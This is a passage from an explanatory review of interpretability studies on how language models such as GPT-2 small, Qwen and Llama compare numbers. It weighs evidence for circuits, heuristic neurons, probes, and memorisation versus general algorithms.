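| 0, 2, 4, 7, 9, 11 | layer 9 | a7.h10, a9.h1 | 9 and 11 |

The third option fits the study's measurements best. In a comparison of sparse features, DistilGPT-2's layer 0 had a cosine similarity of 0.989 with GPT-2's layer 0 but only 0.184 with layer 1, which counts against the second option. The first option doesn't explain why the matching heads in layers 4 and 9 are both head 1, which would happen by chance only one time in twelve. Comparing the weights of a4.h1 with those of GPT-2's heads would give a clearer answer.

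If the developers did copy layer 9, then a4.h1 kept its attention pattern through further training. That is still informative, because copying alone doesn't preserve an ability. Layer 9 also contains two of the heads that supply the correct name in the Mary and John task, yet DistilGPT-2 predicted the right name in only 35.2% of prompts, compared with 94.8% for GPT-2.

The 94.8% conflicts with Xu's claim that GPT-2 small can't do the Mary and John task, which he based on its preferring the right name in only 57% of prompts. The higher figure fits better with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for this task, so Xu's GPT-2 result may reflect a problem with the prompts. Xu didn't test GPT-2 on years, so this doesn't directly affect the year results, but it is a reason to repeat his experiments.

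### How Qwen finds the larger of two numbers

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* examines a task whose prompt contains two complete numbers, whereas the year task's prompt contains only one. After one worked example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes a prompt such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". It answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

The direction that the researchers found in layer 13 holds the first number's size. A head in layer 14 copies this to the position of the second number, where the residual stream already contains the second number's size along a direction of its own. The relevant part of the residual stream is then a sum:

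$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ turn each number into a position along its direction. The directions are nearly at right angles, so the sum keeps the two numbers distinct. Each pair has its own point on a plane, and a line separates the pairs with a larger first number from those with a larger second number.

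MLP neurons in layer 14 work on parts of this plane. Some compare the numbers within a limited range, and others only detect that the numbers fall in a certain range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results into a signal that indicates which number is larger. The researchers identified twelve important neurons, six in each layer.

To test the directions, they ran the model on two prompts and transferred only one direction's value from the first run to the second. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the new vector is

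$$x' = x + u\,\big(u\cdot(x_{\text{clean}} - x)\big)$$

Suppose one prompt has the numbers 60 and 10, and another has 3 and 10. Transferring the size of the 60 to the 3 makes the model answer 3 to the second prompt. The model now treats the first number as larger, but still reads the number itself from the second prompt. The comparison therefore determines which position holds the answer, and a later step retrieves the number there.

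The table shows how often this succeeded on 400 new examples.

| What the researchers transferred | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| First number's size, at its own position | 94.0% | not tested |
| First number's size, in the layer 14 head's output | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Second number's size, at its own position | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| The whole plane | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| One direction for the result, in layer 15 | 100.0% | 65.5% |

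These causal results are more specific than the tests of ordered years in GPT-2 small. The researchers also moved the vectors to different places on the plane, and the model's answers changed as expected. When they kept the twelve neurons at their old values, transferring the plane worked much less often.

The researchers don't claim that Qwen needs these parts, because the model may have other ways to find the answer. They found most of the directions with distributed alignment search, which can find shortcuts that the model doesn't normally use. The head and neurons they found independently make it less likely that these directions are such shortcuts. The direction $v_2$ didn't require this search because it is the first principal component at the second number's position. PCA found a useful direction for the second number but missed the one for the first.

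### Keeping track of the largest number so far

With three numbers, Qwen seems to repeat the comparison as it reads. At each number after the first, it stores a flag for whether that number is the largest so far:

$$\alpha_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_t = \max(y_1,\dots,y_t)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For the numbers 12, 45 and 30, the flag is 1 at 45 and 0 at 30. The last number with a flag of 1 is the maximum, so the model could find the answer by checking the flags from the end. The researchers suggest that it might do this, but they didn't test it. They did find a head in layer 20 that attends to the position of the largest number just before the model answers.

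The causal evidence is weaker for three numbers than for two. Changing the flags shifted the logits towards a different position but often didn't change the answer, so the researchers measured the size of the shift instead. The flags are also specific to a task with several complete numbers. A flag would not help in GPT-2 small's year task, where the model has to give higher probability to dozens of possible endings.

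### Models that contain the answer but don't give it

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, studied harder comparisons, such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They trained linear probes on the hidden states (the residual stream vectors after each layer) of seven open models with seven to eight billion parameters. There were three kinds of probe:

- One predicted the logarithm of each number from the number's last token.
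- One predicted which number was larger from the last token of the prompt.
- One predicted the logarithm of the ratio between the numbers, also from the last token of the prompt.

In Mistral-7B, the first kind recovered numbers with a median error of 2.3% on the researchers' own prompts and about 19% in scientific papers. Across the seven models, the second kind identified the larger number in 93.5% to 98.9% of 1,600 test prompts, but the models' own answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. All seven models could compare numbers written in the same notation.

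A probe may do some of the calculation itself. If the last hidden state contains the logarithms of both numbers, a linear probe can subtract one from the other to identify the larger number, even if the model never compares them. The third kind of probe could use the same subtraction to find the ratio.

For three of the seven models, the probe for which number is larger did about as well as using the sign of the predicted ratio, so there is little evidence of a separate comparison. For the other four, the probe did clearly better when the numbers were close. The researchers take this as a sign that those four models compare the numbers internally.

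The models may still not use the result. In the main test, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B almost always gave the second number, whatever the numbers were. The answer in the prompt's worked example was also the second number. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the example, Llama-2-7B always chose the first number. GPT-2 small's failure on "17YY is smaller than 17" may be similar.

Yuchi and colleagues also tested whether better internal representations lead to better answers. They fine-tuned the models on comparisons, with and without an extra term in the training objective that rewarded hidden states from which a probe could read the larger number. Fine-tuning without the extra term raised the average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, and fine-tuning with it raised the average to 94.8%. The extra term helped six of the seven models, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly worse with it.

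The answers improved when the researchers changed the training objective, so this is causal evidence about training. It doesn't show how the original models produced their answers. To show that, the researchers would have had to change a model's hidden states while it was answering, as in the Qwen experiments.

### Which parts of the GPT-2 small account recur?

The best-supported similarity is that attention heads move a number's value to the position where the model uses it. MLP neurons also do the comparison in Qwen, but for a different task.

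| Part of the GPT-2 small account | Evidence in other models | Is it causal? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads carry the number to a later position | large effect in Pythia 1B, smaller in OLMo 1B and OLMoE; one head in Qwen | yes |
| A head like a9.h1 takes part | successor heads in Pythia; a similar head in DistilGPT-2 | partly for Pythia, no for DistilGPT-2 |
| Several MLP neurons share the comparison | twelve neurons in Qwen | yes |
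| MLPs raise a range of later years | large direct contributions from DistilGPT-2's last two MLPs | no |
| The model represents numbers in order | Qwen uses directions for size; probes find size in seven other models | yes for Qwen, no for the probes |

Qwen's neurons are the closest parallel to those in MLP 10, since in both models no single neuron in the first stage handles every case. Some transcoder features in GPT-2 small also respond to limited ranges of start years, like the layer 14 neurons in Qwen. But Qwen's task has only two possible answers, so its layer 15 can combine the partial comparisons into one signal, while GPT-2 small has to make a different set of endings more likely for each start year.

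The biggest open question about the year task is what the MLPs do in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE. Pythia 1B would be the easiest to study first, because five heads account for most of its performance. Researchers could patch its later MLPs with 01 prompts and use the logit lens to see whether they produce the same triangle as MLPs 9 and 10 in GPT-2 small.

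## Is this a rule for comparing numbers or a store of memorised answers?

The experiments on GPT-2 small don't settle this question, but they fit best with a third possibility: many partial rules each favour later years for some start years, and together they make a fairly accurate comparison. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and generalisation, but much of their argument is about when the model uses the circuit, not how the circuit compares years.

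### Three possibilities

A general procedure would put the start year and each candidate ending on a common scale and favour the higher endings. A lookup table would store a list of later years for each start year. Partial rules, or heuristics, would each cover some cases, such as "after a start year in the 30s, favour 40 and above". The three make different predictions:

| Possibility | A start year missing from the training text | Removing one part of the mechanism |
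|---|---|---|
| General procedure | the model handles it | harms all start years |
| Lookup table | the model has no stored answer | harms one start year, or a few |
| Partial rules | the model handles it if existing rules cover it | harms a group of start years |

GPT-2 small has more than enough weights to store a table of memorised answers. The table would need 9,700 entries (100 year endings for each of 97 start years), while the output matrix of MLP 10 alone has about 2.4 million weights.

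The possibilities also overlap. There are only 97 start years, and a table that covers them all gives the same answers as a perfect procedure. A table in which neighbouring start years share a row is hard to tell apart from a set of partial rules.

A circuit shows which components carry the start year and which ones use it, so finding one doesn't settle whether the model compares numbers or recalls memorised answers. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that the heads could be passing the start year to MLPs that have memorised which years come later. Path patching would give the same results in that case, because replacing 32 with 01 would make the MLPs retrieve the answers memorised for 01, and the prediction would get worse.

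### The argument for something in between

Hanna and colleagues see the circuit's use in several contexts and the model's ordered representation of years as signs of numerical knowledge. But they found no causal evidence that the order matters, and the model can't do related operations such as "less-than" or "equal-to", which they see as signs against a general mechanism. They add that even if the circuit only retrieves memorised facts, the model still has to recognise a suitable prompt, find the relevant number and activate the right mechanism. They conclude that the mechanism is "something in between the two", but accept that their evidence isn't definitive.

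GPT-2 small uses the same components for years and prices, which rules out the narrowest kind of memorisation. If the model had only memorised phrases like "from 1732 to 1748", we would not expect it to use those components for the price of a necklace. But it could still be using a lookup table, which would work equally well for years and prices.

The ordered representations are also weak evidence for a rule, because the order could carry over from the embeddings. The lack of evidence that this order affects the model's predictions is equally weak support for memorised answers, because the attempts to remove the order may have been incomplete.

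The point about recognition is the main reason for saying that the model does more than memorise. But the model isn't very selective, since it also uses the circuit for random number sequences and for sentences that require an earlier year. Even a very selective trigger could activate a lookup table, so we can't infer from this point how the MLPs make the comparison.

### What does the failure on less-than show?

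GPT-2 small might fail on less-than tasks because it can't identify which numbers are smaller, or because it doesn't detect that the prompt calls for a smaller one.

The circuit already separates earlier endings from later ones. If we reversed the sign of what MLPs 9 and 10 add to the two-digit logits, they would favour the earlier endings. So the model has most of the information that less-than requires, but seems to lack a link between sentences like "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" and the reversed preference. That link could be missing whether the model uses a rule or a table of memorised answers, so its failure on less-than doesn't help us choose between them.

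The clearest case of a recognition failure is the prompt "17YY is smaller than 17", which the model completed by repeating YY. A number larger than YY would have been correct, and the model can produce such numbers in other prompts.

The falling sequence, which left the model with no preference, is harder to interpret. The model's upward bias took 20 random numbers to disappear completely, so five falling numbers may be too few to establish a pattern. Researchers could repeat the test with 20 falling numbers. If the model then favoured smaller endings, that would show it can do less-than when the context is clear enough.

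The claim about "equal-to" has little direct support, since none of the published prompts has an equal number as its correct answer. The closest prompt is the sequence with an exact next term, which requires the model to work out a step size.

A person who understands the order of numbers can use it in both directions. These failures are therefore evidence against general mathematical ability, but they are compatible with a rule that works in only one direction.

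### What the features in MLP 10 suggest

The transcoder features that respond to ranges of start years fit the partial-rules reading best. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* suggests that a small set of these features may "(approximately)" account for what MLP 10 does.

The transcoder features don't rule out the other readings. A table with one row for every ten start years would produce similar features. A general procedure built from many units that switch on at different years could too, since each unit would cover only part of the range even if their combined output were exact. The transcoder's training may also favour features that cover ranges of years, because it rewards having only a few features active at once.

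Researchers could test the predictions in the table above directly by removing one feature at a time and measuring the probability difference separately for each start year. This would show whether the damage affects one year, a range of years or all of them. A study of arithmetic in larger models used a similar approach.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models use an algorithm or memory to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They tested two Llama 3 models, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The prompts used numbers from 0 to 300, and every number and answer was a single token.

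In Llama 3 8B, the circuit resembled the one in GPT-2 small. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where MLPs in the second half of the model produced the answer. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 when all other components were fixed at their average output. Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough.

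The researchers then plotted how active each of these neurons was for every pair of numbers. Many had a recognisable pattern, such as responding when one of the numbers or the answer was in a certain range, had a particular digit, or left a particular remainder when divided by a certain number. An automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one such pattern.

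Rules like these can combine to give an exact answer. One neuron in the model favours answers between 150 and 180 when the correct answer is in that range. Suppose a second neuron favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178. Only 158 satisfies all three, so it gets the most support.

To test whether the model depends on the rules, the researchers removed all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy, initially about 95%, fell by an average of 29 points on prompts where that type's rule applied, and by less on other prompts. They also used each prompt's numbers and correct answer to predict which neurons the model would need. Removing those neurons did much more harm than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

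Part of this result follows from how the researchers classified the neurons. For rules about the answer, they considered how much a neuron raised the correct answer's logit, so removing that neuron should reduce accuracy. Some neurons may also have matched a rule by chance, because the list of rules was long, with many ranges, digit patterns and eleven possible divisors. Still, the result is good evidence that many specialised neurons contribute to the answer, which we would not expect if the model used a single procedure such as column subtraction.

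The model's mistakes also fit this explanation. Prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. In Pythia 6.9B, the researchers found the same dependence on heuristics at every training stage they examined, and no sign that the model had used a different mechanism earlier.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor simple memorisation. Their conclusion is similar to Hanna and colleagues' but more specific, because it describes how the model computes the answer. Partial rules should be even more useful for years than for arithmetic, since dozens of endings are correct, so a rough preference is often enough.

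### Comparing quantities with units

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The questions covered lengths and masses in metric and imperial units.

The correct answer depends on the sign of a margin:

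$$m = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of their units. The first quantity is larger if $m$ is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using base-10 logarithms, the number difference is 1.96 and the unit difference is −2. The margin is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

All seven models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was close to zero. To find out why, the researchers fitted linear models to predict how strongly a language model preferred one answer over the other. The table shows how much of the variation in this preference each kind of information explained in new examples, for Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths. "Close comparisons" are those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

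| Information used for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities converted to a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Size of the number difference and the unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The last row is good evidence for heuristics. In close comparisons with different units, the larger number always comes with the smaller unit, so number size and unit size don't reliably show which quantity is larger. Yet these two cues predict the model's preferences well.

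The 0.022 for the exact margin is less informative than it looks. The researchers entered the margin as a continuous number, while the cues in the last row had only a sign. If a model always answered correctly and with the same confidence, and the margins were spread evenly from −10 to 10, the exact margin would explain only about 3% of its preferences in close comparisons. This is because a straight line fits a sudden switch at zero badly. Including the sign of the exact margin would make the comparison fairer.

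The researchers also used distributed alignment search to find the number difference and the unit difference inside the model. They replaced each with its value from a different prompt and checked whether the answer changed as expected. In the four layers for which they report repeated runs, it did in 88% to 96% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Replacing the two quantities on a common scale worked less well.

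This suggests that the model compares the numbers and the units separately instead of converting each quantity first. It doesn't show that the model combines the two differences inexactly. The researchers calculated the expected answer by adding the differences, which is the correct rule, so a model that followed it exactly would also pass. The evidence for heuristics comes mainly from the errors in close comparisons.

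Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a simple comparison rule that gives the wrong answer for at least one pair of quantities. They acknowledge that their methods don't identify a unique mechanism. They also looked at example answers from a Qwen3 model trained to reason in writing. This model often converted the units correctly before answering, so a model may be able to apply a rule step by step even if similar models rely on cues when they answer immediately.

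### What an exact algorithm looks like

Researchers have found an exact algorithm in much smaller networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied transformers trained only on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. With 113 as the divisor, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7.

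The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For the numbers $a$ and $b$ and a frequency $\omega$, it uses identities such as

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

It then scores each candidate answer $c$ by adding up $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$ terms over several frequencies. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder, because the angles then cancel. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by examining the weights and activations and by removing selected frequencies.

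A network trained on modular addition can also be tested on pairs of numbers left out of its training data, which is very hard to do with GPT-2 small. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) trained networks on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the other 8,939 for testing. A table of the training answers would have no entries for the test pairs, so a network that gets them right must have learned something more general.

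Even these networks contain both memorised answers and a general algorithm for part of their training. Nanda and colleagues found that they first memorise the training answers, then gradually build the algorithm, and later remove the memorised answers. GPT-2 small could likewise have memorised common year spans while using rules for the rest.

A simple mechanism can also look irregular when researchers analyse it in the wrong way. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use a much messier method than those trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributed this to researchers' use of a mathematical transform suited to addition. With the right transform, the paper found that the network converts multiplication into addition. The varied patterns of the neurons in MLP 10 therefore don't prove that GPT-2 small has no general rule.

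The text OpenAI used to train GPT-2 almost certainly contains every two-digit number many times, so researchers can't test the existing model on start years it has never seen. They could train a new model of the same size after removing, for example, every span or range whose first number ends in 47, while keeping 47 in other kinds of text. If this model still favoured later years after 1747, it could not be relying on a memorised list for that start year. A sharp cutoff at 47 would be stronger evidence for a general procedure, since broad partial rules would probably make the cutoff less sharp.
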